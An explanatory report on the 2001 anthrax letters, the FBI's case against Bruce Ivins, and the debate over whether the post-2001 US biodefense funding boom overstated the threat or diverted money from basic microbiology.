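# Bioterrorism warnings and the US biodefense funding boom after 2001

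## What were the 2001 anthrax letters, and who was already warning of bioterrorism?

Biodefense protects people against the deliberate release of disease agents or toxins through research, planning, and the purchase of drugs and vaccines. In the United States it was a minor government activity until the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Federal spending on it then rose about tenfold within four years. Critics later argued that scientists, agencies and contractors who gained from the money had overstated the danger, and those accused responded. A similar argument is now under way about artificial intelligence. AI companies and biosecurity researchers warn that AI systems could help people make biological weapons, and some of them also fund or sell defenses.

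### The letters

The bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax and forms spores, tough dormant cells that can survive as a dry powder. Spores that enter through the skin cause sores that are rarely fatal with treatment, while inhaled spores cause a far deadlier illness. Anthrax does not usually spread between people, so an attacker has to expose each victim to the spores.

The main official account of the attack is the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), titled after the FBI's name for the case. Someone mailed the first letters in Princeton, New Jersey, on September 17 or 18, 2001, a week after the September 11 attacks. One went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and one to the *New York Post*. Another apparently went to American Media, a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, but nobody ever found the envelope. Two more letters, postmarked October 9,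 went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy in Washington. All four surviving letters were photocopies of handwritten notes dated "09-11-01," with the lines "Death to America," "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great."

For over two weeks nobody knew that an attack had taken place. Doctors attributed the first skin infections to spider bites and other harmless causes. On October 4, officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, had anthrax, and he died the next day. On October 15, an intern opened the Daschle letter in the Hart Senate Office Building. The powder drifted hundreds of feet through the building, according to *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, a 2011 ProPublica investigation with PBS *Frontline* and the McClatchy newspapers. The cleanup took months.

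The letters made 22 people ill, 11 with inhalation anthrax and 11 with skin anthrax. Five died, all of inhalation anthrax. They were Stevens; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood mail center in Washington; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut whose mail had probably picked up spores from other letters.

The letters, which held perhaps four or five grams of powder in total, caused disruption far out of proportion to the number of victims. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and investigators detected them in seven of the 26 buildings tested on Capitol Hill. The Postal Service closed Brentwood for more than two years and a second sorting center, near Trenton, for more than three.

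### The case against Bruce Ivins

Al Qaeda was the obvious suspect. Mauroni (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, recalls that the Army sent vehicles with biological detectors to monitor the air around the Pentagon, where he was then an analyst. But the FBI soon settled on a different profile, according to a *New York Times* article by Scott Shane and Eric Lichtblau, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2008). Agents suspected a disgruntled American scientist or technician, perhaps a biodefense specialist, who wanted to raise an alarm about bioterrorism. The sender had taped the envelope seams, and the notes mentioned anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin. A group that mainly wanted to kill would have been unlikely to give its victims the chance to get treatment.

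The FBI first spent years investigating the wrong man, a former Army scientist named Steven Hatfill. The government eventually paid him a settlement, which ProPublica put at $5.8 million. On August 6, 2008, federal officials named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He was an anthrax specialist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), the biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had died of an overdose eight days earlier, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so the case against him never went to trial.

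The case against Ivins centered on a flask of spores labeled RMR-1029, which he had created and kept. The FBI concluded that the spores in the letters descended from that batch. Investigators then examined everyone else with access to it, including staff at outside laboratories that had received samples, and ruled them out. Security records put Ivins in his laboratory suite for more than 31 hours on nights and weekends in September 2001, compared with a couple of hours in a normal month earlier that year. The Princeton mailbox was near an office of a college sorority he had been obsessed with for decades, but prosecutors had no evidence placing him at the mailbox. In the Department of Justice's *Transcript of Amerithrax Investigation Press Conference* (2008), US Attorney Jeff Taylor acknowledged that some of the evidence was circumstantial and that there was no conclusive handwriting match.

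The alleged motive is the part of the case most relevant to the later dispute over biodefense money. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. The Department of Justice wrote that by the summer of 2001 the existing vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics were blaming it for the illnesses of Gulf War veterans, and managers were considering moving him to another disease. Taylor offered as "one theory" that Ivins mailed the letters to make people see the need for the vaccine. If that was his aim, he succeeded, since within months the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the vaccine even though it had not met the original potency standard.

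Ivins's former superiors reject this account. Gerard Andrews, who headed his division, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had already approved a full year's funding for a new vaccine, which was Ivins's real project, and planned to spend well over $15 million on it over five years. That weakens the claim that his program was about to end, but Ivins may still have feared that it was. His emails from September 2001 show that he was worried about the new vaccine as well as the old one.

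Money is a weaker explanation. Ivins shared patent rights in the new vaccine, and federal rules would have let him collect up to $150,000 a year if it reached the market. He received at least $6,000 in royalties and told prosecutors he had given most of it to colleagues. According to his lawyer, prosecutors said privately that they had dismissed financial gain as a motive. They left it out of their final report, and the official theory is that Ivins acted to protect his life's work.

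### What the genetic evidence could show

At the FBI's request, a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the science the FBI had used to link the letters to the flask. When scientists grew spores from the letters on plates, a few colonies looked different from the rest because of mutations. The FBI developed tests for four of these variants. It then collected samples of the same strain of anthrax, known as Ames, from laboratories around the world, tested them for the variants, and found them in the flask, RMR-1029.

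The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) accepted much of this. It found that the FBI had correctly identified the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered the spores. The genetic results were consistent with descent from RMR-1029 but did not prove it, because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Sample collection was also flawed, because the instructions to laboratories were too loose to ensure that they all prepared samples the same way. The committee concluded that the scientific data gave investigators leads but could not by themselves rule out other sources.

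The spores in the letters were not taken directly from the flask, so whoever made them must have grown and purified at least one more batch. The committee saw no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time this required. It might have taken two or three days or several months.

None of this cleared Ivins. The committee did not review the police work, and it took no position on anyone's guilt (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). But the genetics could not support the prosecutors' claim that the flask was "effectively the murder weapon." Claire Fraser-Liggett, a consultant whose work supplied some of the FBI's most important genetic evidence, told ProPublica that she would have voted to acquit. The FBI stood by its conclusion. *The FBI Responds To "The Anthrax Files"* (Wiser and Detzel, 2011) reported that a senior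 official had written to the *New York Times* to dispute the journalists' findings.

The evidence that the spores came from a laboratory's stock is stronger. Scientists isolated the Ames strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and there is no record of another natural outbreak of it. However, the FBI had found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, though no living anthrax, at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program. The National Research Council asked for a fuller review of those samples.

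In *Biological Threats* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, noted that many people had seen the anthrax letters as confirming scenarios of catastrophic bioterrorism. Yet the anthrax appeared to come from a US biodefense laboratory whose capabilities far exceeded those of any terrorist group. If so, the letters were good evidence about what a trained insider could do, but not about al Qaeda.

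### The warnings before 2001

Alarm about biological weapons was much older than the letters, and it was first about weapons held by states. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed people living nearby. The leak persuaded American officials that Moscow was cheating, and the United States renewed its work on defenses. Ivins was among the first scientists hired in the push for new vaccines that followed.

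More alarming details emerged after the Cold War. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Ken Alibek left for the United States the same year. He had been second in command of Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organization behind much of the Soviet program, and he described an enormous effort to turn diseases into weapons. One fear was that unemployed Soviet experts would sell their skills. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg later found, in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, that only about ten scientists were known to have moved to countries that worried Washington, and that most of them had not come from the institutes that mainly served the weapons program.

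The official US count of countries with offensive biological weapons programs rose from four in 1972 to ten in 1989, twelve in 1997 and thirteen in 2001. Leitenberg thinks the true number up to 1989 was closer to four or five, because later intelligence assessments were much more tentative about most of the countries on the list. Iraq did have such a program, and worry about its anthrax led President Bill Clinton to order vaccination for the entire US military.

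The idea that terrorists might do the same spread in the 1990s, especially after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons. Mauroni remembers many panels, workshops and reports, including a detailed 1999 study by the Institute of Medicine on how civilian medicine should prepare. Clinton also took an interest, supposedly influenced by Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, and issued directives on terrorism with unconventional weapons. The government set up a first stockpile of emergency medicines and began training emergency workers in 120 cities. In June 2001, former officials acted out a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter.

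Little of this amounted to a working defense. In Mauroni's judgment, Congress and the executive branch did not care enough to build one until the letters arrived. Many people were warning of bioterrorism before there was much money in it, so the funding boom cannot explain why they started. This somewhat weakens the later charge of self-interest, although the boom could still have affected who joined them and how forcefully they all spoke afterwards.

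### Threat and vulnerability

Much of the disagreement between the people who gave these warnings and their critics concerns two kinds of estimate. A threat assessment is a judgment of who intends to attack, what they can do and how likely they are to try. A vulnerability assessment is an estimate of the harm an attack would do if it happened.

Leitenberg gives an example from 2008, when Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that he would illustrate the "current biological threat environment" by describing what an attack might do to a city like Providence, Rhode Island. That is a vulnerability assessment. It can help a hospital estimate the beds and antibiotics it would need, but its casualty figure doesn't depend on whether any group is preparing such an attack. A threat assessment would have to determine whether any group wanted to carry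 out the attack, had obtained a dangerous strain, and could grow it and spread it through the air.

A sensible biodefense budget needs estimates of both how much harm an attack would do and whether anyone could carry it out, since spending billions makes little sense unless the attack is both harmful and feasible. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the government had only one of these estimates. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO) pointed out in several reports that nobody had made a comprehensive assessment of the bioterrorist threat.

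### The agencies and their terms

Most of the civilian agencies in this history belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for medical research, and one of them, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), received most of the new biodefense research money. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) track outbreaks and set up the medicine stockpile that became the Strategic National Stockpile. The FDA decides which drugs and vaccines may be sold. Outside HHS, the Department of Defense protects troops and runs USAMRIID, while the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, judges which biological agents threaten the population.

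These agencies buy or develop medical countermeasures, such as the anthrax vaccine. Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that protect against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a government list, which includes *Bacillus anthracis*. Anyone who wants to possess a select agent must register and pass security checks.

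Scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, which are rated biosafety level 3 or 4, the top two of four levels. In the "hot suite" where Ivins worked, for example, lower air pressure kept germs from drifting out, and researchers undressed and showered on the way in and out. These precautions guard against accidents but do much less to stop a researcher who means harm, and in 2001 the rules let Ivins work in the suite alone at night.

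## How much did biodefense spending grow, and did it take money from other research?

For most of the period since 2001, the government published no total for biodefense spending. Each department negotiates its own budget with the White House, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) criticized the White House budget office for not adding up the biodefense parts. The commission is a donor-funded panel of former officials, including Tom Daschle, who received one of the anthrax letters while he was a senator. It found biodefense work at 24 federal bodies, including the Department of Education and the Smithsonian Institution. Anyone who wanted a total had to go through the departments' budgets and decide which programs to count.

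Two groups tracked federal biodefense spending for years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* covers 11 departments and agencies and includes the military. Sell and Watson (2013), analysts at the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore, cover nine in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* and leave out programs that protect only troops. The table gives both counts in billions of dollars. The arms-control group's figures for 2007 to 2009 come from its 2008 update, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense*.

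| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (civilian and military) | Sell and Watson (civilian) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.33 | 24.37 for 2001–2005 combined |
| 2002 | 4.97 | |
| 2003 | 5.60 | |
| 2004 | 7.21 | |
| 2005 | 9.51 | |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 |
| 2007 | 6.23 | 5.49 |
| 2008 | 6.46 (estimate) | 5.46 |
| 2009 | 8.97 (request) | 8.18 |
| 2010 | | 5.65 |
| 2011 | | 5.73 |
| 2012 | | 5.56 |
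| 2013 | | 5.86 (estimate) |
| 2014 | | 6.69 (request) |

How much biodefense spending grew depends heavily on what one counts. Federal fiscal year 2001 ended on September 30, four days before officials announced the first anthrax case. Civilian spending rose from about $414 million that year to about $7.6 billion in 2005, roughly eighteen times as much. Total spending, including the military, rose only sevenfold because the 2001 figure already contained $734 million for the Department of Defense, whose biodefense spending then less than doubled. The tenfold rise that people usually cite lies between the two and is a fair round number.

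The 2005 peak also partly reflects how Project BioShield's money was counted. BioShield, which guarantees purchases of medical countermeasures, received its money in three large blocks, in fiscal 2004, 2005 and 2009. Agencies could spend each block over several years, but both counts include the whole block in the year it became available. Without BioShield, spending rises about fivefold by 2005 in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count, and Sell and Watson's civilian figure stays between $5.4 billion and $6.1 billion from 2006 to 2013. Spending therefore jumped between 2001 and 2004 and then stayed roughly level for a decade.

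The arms-control group counted $48 billion in biodefense spending from 2001 to 2008. More than half went to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose annual biodefense funding rose from $324 million to over $4 billion. Research of all kinds received about $20 billion of the total. Efforts to stop anyone from acquiring biological weapons, such as export controls and work with former Soviet weapons scientists, received $874 million, less than 2 percent.

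Later figures are harder to compare. By Watson (2018), *Federal funding for health security in FY2019*, the series that Sell and Watson worked on had broadened to cover "health security." For 2026 there are budgets for individual agencies. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* for the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that prepares for health emergencies, is $3.3 billion, which is $355 million less than Congress provided for 2026. At NIAID, about a third of a $6.6 billion budget goes to dangerous pathogens and related threats, according to *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, a news brief from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. ASPR's 2026 funding and that share of NIAID's budget add up to almost $6 billion, close to the whole civilian total for 2013. The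 comparison is loose because both budgets also cover natural outbreaks and chemical or radiation hazards, and prices have risen since 2013.

In a multiyear budget, ASPR (2026) reported that the federal agencies responsible for medical countermeasures need an estimated $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 through 2029, about twice what they would get at the funding levels proposed for 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* put the request for the last three of those years at $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat. The estimate deliberately ignores competing priorities, and it comes from the agencies that would receive the money.

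### Why published totals differ

Published totals for the boom years differ because they include different spending. A well-known early figure puts civilian spending at $14.5 billion over the four years through fiscal 2004. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's annual figures for the same years add up to $19.1 billion, or $14.3 billion without the Department of Defense ($4.1 billion) and the Postal Service ($0.8 billion). Those two items explain most of the gap, though the match is partly luck because the civilian figure includes a few Defense Department programs.

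The two counts have similar totals but cover different programs and years. In April 2008 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote that the government had spent or allocated "nearly $50 billion." Its figures, which include military programs, add up to $48.0 billion through fiscal 2008 and $57.0 billion with the request for 2009. Sell and Watson's civilian figures add up to $49.3 billion through fiscal 2009.

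Over the same nine years, the two counts differ by $7.6 billion. Both include about $31.5 billion for HHS. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Department of Defense, for which the arms-control group counts $11.9 billion and Sell and Watson count $4.8 billion, and from about $1.3 billion for the Postal Service, which Sell and Watson leave out.

Totals as high as $64 billion by 2009 have also circulated, but neither set of figures adds up to that. The higher totals may include money meant only for pandemic flu, which both groups exclude. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed nearly $8 billion of it separately, and adding that to its $57 billion gives about $65 billion, though this is only a guess.

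Even a careful count of biodefense spending takes a good deal of judgment about what to include. The arms-control group once cut its estimate of Defense Department spending by $250 million to $300 million a year after working out how much of one program went to chemical and radiological threats. It generally counted a program in full if the biological part was too hard to separate. It left out general emergency preparedness, though some of that would surely help in a biological attack.

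### Money that serves more than one purpose

A harder problem is that most biodefense programs also have other goals. Sell and Watson checked each biodefense program in the fiscal 2014 budget request for goals beyond protecting civilians from a deliberate attack. Programs with such goals accounted for $5.86 billion of the $6.69 billion total, or 88 percent. The other $835 million was for programs devoted entirely to biodefense.

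The first group includes a program that helps hospitals handle a sudden surge of patients from any cause, and National Guard teams that respond to many kinds of disaster. NIAID's biodefense research program is also in this group because it funds basic research on how infections and the immune system work. Sell and Watson note that biodefense is a secondary goal for some of the programs in this group. The second group includes BioWatch, a network of air samplers that monitors the air over cities for biological agents.

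A critic could therefore use the article to say that the government planned to spend $6.69 billion on biodefense in 2014, while a defender could use it to say $835 million, counting only money purely for biodefense. From 2001 to 2014 the total was $78.8 billion, of which $13.9 billion was purely for biodefense. BioShield alone accounts for over 40 percent of the $13.9 billion.

The amount the country spent because it feared bioterrorism is somewhere between the two figures. The classification puts each program wholly in one group or the other. The smaller figure is too low because it leaves out NIAID's program, which counts as serving several purposes even though part of it paid for research on smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. The larger figure is too high because many of the hospital and public health programs would have some value even if nobody ever attacked. The classification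 also goes by what programs are meant to do, so a program can count as helping against natural disease even if it does little about it.

The same ambiguity affects the charge that biodefense took money from other science, because the charge is weaker if most of the money also served ordinary medicine. In 2005, several hundred microbiologists said their own field had lost a great deal of funding.

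### The microbiologists' open letter

Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organized an open letter to NIH director Elias Zerhouni, which *Science* published on March 4, 2005. According to *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, a digest of newspaper reports by California Healthline, all 758 signers had received NIH grants to study bacteria and fungi or had served on the committees that award them. Ross (2007) reported in *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* that Ebright, who called the letter a "no-confidence vote," had signed up a majority of the 1,143 scientists NIH funded in these fields.

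The letter compared the grants that NIAID awarded in fiscal 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. It sorted them into three groups by the microbes their abstracts mentioned: those the government considered likely weapons, such as the ones that cause anthrax and plague; other disease-causing microbes; and model microbes, the well-understood species in which scientists study how microbes work in general. The final column below is not in the letter. It corrects for the second period being eight months shorter, a point NIAID raised in reply.

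| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |

The letter described the first change as a 1,500 percent increase, though fifteen times as many is strictly a 1,400 percent increase. It called the shift "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research."

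The signers wanted NIH to start new programs for basic research on microbes and to widen its definition of biodefense to include that research. They also asked NIH to merge the panels that reviewed applications on bioweapons agents with those that reviewed basic microbiology, so that all applicants would face the same standard. As a first step, they proposed a committee of eminent microbiologists to plan the changes.

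These critics of biodefense were competing for money, just as its advocates were. They depended on NIH grants, and one of their proposals would have opened the biodefense budget to their own field. That is no reason to dismiss their figures.

Some signers also worried about whether young scientists could still enter the field. Carol Gross, who studies the bacterium *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, told the university's news service that she had kept her own grants but many excellent scientists had not, and that it had become very difficult for young people to start. Her colleague David Toczyski, who also signed, accepted that bioterrorism research needed significant funding but objected to what he saw as the political motive behind the shift.

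### NIAID's reply

NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, immediately questioned the letter's accuracy. Two weeks later, the institute published a detailed answer, NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The institute mainly argued that the biodefense money was in addition to its funding for other research. Between fiscal 2001 and 2005, NIAID's biodefense budget rose from $42 million to $1,658 million. Its budget for all other research also rose by 32 percent, from $1,999 million to $2,646 million.

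NIAID then made three objections to the letter's method.

The most serious was that the letter counted grants from only four review panels, the committees of scientists who score applications. According to NIAID, 21 panels reviewed the applications for the bacterial physiology grants it awarded in fiscal 2000, and 30 did so in 2004. If applications had moved from the four panels to newer ones, the letter would have shown a fall in grants even if the total had stayed the same.

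But NIAID did not show that this had happened. It published a graph in which awards for bacterial physiology across all panels rose sharply once the biodefense money arrived in 2003, but which does not separate biodefense grants from the rest. Research on how the anthrax bacterium divides is also bacterial physiology, so total awards could have risen while grants for model microbes fell, which was the signers' complaint. The obvious test was to repeat the letter's comparison across all the panels. NIAID was much better placed than Ebright to do this, but its reply does not include it.

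NIAID's second objection was to how the letter identified grants. Ebright's figures relied on CRISP, a public NIH database that held the abstracts of funded projects but no dollar amounts. Searching it for the name of a disease returned every abstract that mentioned the name, including those of projects that studied something else. NIAID pointed out that "plague" appeared in more abstracts than there were grants to study the plague bacterium.

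This error matters mainly if it grew between the two periods, and it may well have. Once biodefense money was available, applicants had a reason to mention anthrax or plague wherever they plausibly could. If they added such a mention to the abstract of an ordinary genetics project, the project would probably have moved from a shrinking category to the growing one, exaggerating both trends. Nobody has measured how often this happened, but it cannot explain most of the growth, because by NIAID's own classification, biodefense research grants rose from 82 in 2000 to 741 in 2004.

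NIAID's last objection was that the first period lasted 60 months and the second only 52. NIAID was right about this flaw. The letter's 41 percent decline matches the raw counts of 490 and 289 grants, so it does not appear to include any adjustment. At the same monthly rate, 289 grants in 52 months would be about 333 in 60 months (289 × 60/52), which is still 32 percent below 490. This calculation assumes that NIH makes awards evenly through the year.

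The comparison has another weakness, which NIAID did not mention. The letter's second period began in October 2000, a year before the anthrax attacks and two years before the big increase in NIAID's budget. NIAID supported only 95 biodefense research grants in fiscal 2001 and 190 in 2002, out of more than 3,300 each year. If grants for model microbes were already falling in those years, biodefense was probably not the main reason, but the letter's totals do not show when they fell.

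The letter's three categories also add up to 1,243 grants in the second period, even with eight months missing, compared with 1,150 in the first. In the panels that Ebright examined, NIAID was funding more microbiology overall and a different mix of it. That supports the signers' claim that priorities had changed, but it is weaker evidence that support for basic microbiology as a whole had fallen by anything like 41 percent.

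### What NIAID's own figures leave open

NIAID's figures have problems too. Its "non-biodefense" budget covers everything else the institute does, including HIV and allergy research, so basic bacteriology could have shrunk without visibly changing the total. NIAID also listed large increases between 2000 and 2004 for particular diseases, including 105 percent for tuberculosis, 40 percent for malaria and 560 percent for *Shigella*, which causes dysentery. These increases are good evidence that research on common infections did not collapse, but none of them concerns model microbes. NIAID also acknowledged that biodefense money had paid for some of the increases, so they cannot show that the rest of the budget kept up by itself.

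The growth in biodefense spending also partly reflects what NIAID counted as biodefense. Before fiscal 2003, NIAID paid for much of its work on anthrax, plague and similar diseases from its general microbiology funds. It then began charging those studies to the biodefense budget, which increased biodefense spending without adding any research. The biodefense label also covered more than 50 organisms, including drug-resistant tuberculosis, influenza and *Salmonella*. The rise from $42 million to $1,658 million therefore overstates how much new work on bioweapons agents NIAID funded, though it is unclear by how much.

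NIAID says that moving old anthrax and plague grants to the new biodefense budget freed general funds for other diseases. If so, the 32 percent rise in its other research money understates what those other fields gained. The relabeling affects Ebright's count less, because he sorted grants by the words in their abstracts rather than by which budget paid for them.

After fiscal 2003, NIAID spent more on research project grants outside biodefense but funded fewer of them. The number peaked at 3,478 that year, then fell to 3,376 in 2004 and an estimated 3,280 in 2005, a drop of almost 6 percent over two years. Biodefense grants rose from 491 to an estimated 887 over the same period. Spending on the non-biodefense grants rose from $1,483 million to $1,622 million, so the average grant cost about 16 percent more. NIAID blamed the drop in grant numbers on rising costs over the life of each grant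 while its budget was flattening.

That explanation fits the figures, but bacteriologists whose applications failed still saw the number of biodefense grants nearly double. In fiscal 2004, biodefense applications succeeded only slightly more often than others, at 25.9 percent compared with 23.5 percent. NIAID did not give rates for earlier years or separate rates for basic microbiology, so it is hard to tell whether the signers' chances had worsened.

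NIAID and the signers disagreed less about review panels than it seemed. NIAID replied that the same panels already reviewed biodefense and other applications when scientists proposed their own projects. It said that when the institute itself invited applications on a biodefense topic, it used special panels and set aside money to fund them. This was roughly the separate track that the signers wanted to end, but NIAID argued that the reserved money was biodefense money and did not compete with anything else.

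### Was the money truly additional?

Biodefense funding almost certainly did not come out of NIAID's budget for other research. That budget rose every year from 2000 to 2005. Between 2003 and 2005, when biodefense was at its height and budgets were tightening, it grew by 8 percent, slightly faster than the 7 percent for non-biodefense research across NIH. If NIAID had been taking money from its other research to pay for biodefense, funding for that research should have grown more slowly than in the rest of NIH.

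NIAID said that the administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research, and that if NIH had not received the money, it would have gone to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. Fauci told reporters the same thing and added that money sent elsewhere would not have gone through NIH's usual grant review (California Healthline). This is plausible, because the White House wanted vaccines and drugs against specific agents and had no evident plan to spend the same sum on basic bacteriology. But the claim came from the institute that had received the money, and nobody could check it because no alternative budget was ever written.

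Biodefense may also have made it easier for Congress to limit funding for NIH's other research. Growth in that funding fell from 9.7 percent in fiscal 2003 to 5.0 percent in 2004 and 1.8 percent in 2005. A simpler explanation is that Congress had just finished doubling the NIH budget and was likely to slow down afterward anyway. Some NIH scientists seem to have been wary of blaming biodefense. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of them wrote to Zerhouni in March 2005 to protest the agency's funding priorities, but that their letter avoided that accusation.

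Even if biodefense money was added to existing research budgets, it could still draw scientists away from other work. In his letter, Ebright complained of a "massive efflux" of institutions and investigators as well as funding. A laboratory that takes up anthrax usually has less time for its earlier research, however generous the new grant. NIAID did not really dispute this. It answered that scientists always move toward new fields, and that those working on biodefense were still adding to knowledge about infectious disease. Here the two sides disagreed about how much the loss mattered, which better grant counts would not have resolved.

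Neither side produced the evidence needed to settle the remaining questions. They needed a single classification of grants by organism and purpose, applied to every review panel and every year since the mid-1990s, and a list of the older grants that NIAID had moved into the biodefense budget. Application numbers and success rates for basic microbiology would show whether its scientists were losing competitions or applying for different work. Internal budget papers from 2002 might show what the administration would have requested for NIH without the anthrax letters. The available evidence suggests that biodefense did not take money from NIAID's other research as a whole. It probably drew some scientists away from basic microbiology, but the loss to particular fields is unknown.

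After the protest, Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers of both letters, and more than 50 members of the American Society for Microbiology later attended a meeting at NIH to identify missed opportunities in basic research. But in 2007 Ebright told Ross that no substantive change in policy or funding seemed to have followed.

### The argument about public health

Many signers had the simpler complaint that the government had its priorities wrong. Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist, compared the five people who died in the anthrax attacks with the "thousands and millions" who die every year of malaria, cholera and other infections (California Healthline). The comparison is powerful but not quite fair, because biodefense is meant to prevent an attack far worse than the one in 2001. The value of biodefense depends on how likely such an attack is, and the government had started the spending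 boom without a comprehensive threat assessment.

A *Washington Post* editorial suggested that the microbiologists did not understand the security threat. *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, includes two replies. Alan Pearson, who worked at the Center, wrote that the real problem was how little the country had seriously discussed the threat. David Fidler agreed with the *Post* that the country had to deal with bioterrorism, but warned that billions spent on anthrax and tularemia, another bacterial disease, would not help if bird flu became a pandemic.

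The federal government soon put money into flu. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed this separately, at nearly $8 billion, which was more than biodefense cost in most years. The broader charge that biodefense deprived public health of money is hard to support for the early years. The CDC received the most of any agency in the center's count for 2001 to 2008, with $11.6 billion, compared with $10.4 billion for NIH. Some of the CDC money bought medicines for the national stockpile, but some went to state and local health departments that had been short of funds.

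That support later shrank. Under the 2014 budget request, the CDC's spending on state and local preparedness would have been 30 percent below its 2002 level, and the program for hospitals 46 percent below its 2006 level, according to Sell and Watson, even though total civilian biodefense spending was higher than in 2006. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later complained that detection systems of doubtful value received millions every year while hospitals got "pennies per person," and it blamed a habit of basing each budget on the previous one, whatever the threat. It also noted that biodefense itself lost money in 2016, when part of the funding to fight the Zika virus came out of existing biodefense programs.

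### The 2026 dispute over NIAID's money

NIAID is now moving away from the "biodefense" label, which brought it a lot of money. In early 2026, its staff were told to delete that term and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, and employees expected both subjects to lose priority in a reorganization, according to a *Nature* report that CIDRAP summarized.

Another accusation of diversion, this time to the military, came in September. *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026), by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, charged that the Pentagon had quietly arranged access to billions of dollars that Congress had given NIH for research on diseases such as influenza, malaria and HIV. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, demanded an end to the arrangement and said the Defense Department already had its own programs for medical countermeasures.

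The *Interagency Agreement* between NIAID and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) lets NIH transfer money to a defense office, which then awards contracts and grants for drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment against pandemic flu, emerging diseases and biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. NIH makes the final decision on requirements for civilian products, and the defense office on those for troops. In 2005 Fauci defended taking biodefense money partly because it kept the research under NIH's own grant review, but the new agreement lets the Pentagon choose who gets the contracts. The agreement leaves the amounts to separate orders, so the billions Democrats cite in their charge are what it could allow. They have asked the administration for a full account of how much it is trying to transfer.

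## What did the warnings claim, and what were they based on?

The strongest argument for the biodefense budget held even without a known plot. Some terrorists had clearly wanted biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had tried to get them and failed, and so had al Qaeda, which sought a disease-causing strain of anthrax between 1997 and 2001. Outsiders learned of Aum's attempts only after the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, so the lack of a known plot was weak evidence that nobody was plotting. After September 11, it was also hard to argue that terrorists would hold back from killing as many people as they could.

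Defenses also take years to build. *Dark Winter*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's account of the June 2001 smallpox exercise, reported that the country had at most 12 million doses of smallpox vaccine and would need at least two to three years to start making more. A government that waited for proof of a plot would probably start too late. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity analyst, told a Senate subcommittee in February 2005 that the details of what terrorists could do that year therefore mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" bring such weapons within their reach. But he did not say when, and a defense needed in five years deserves more money now than one needed in fifty.

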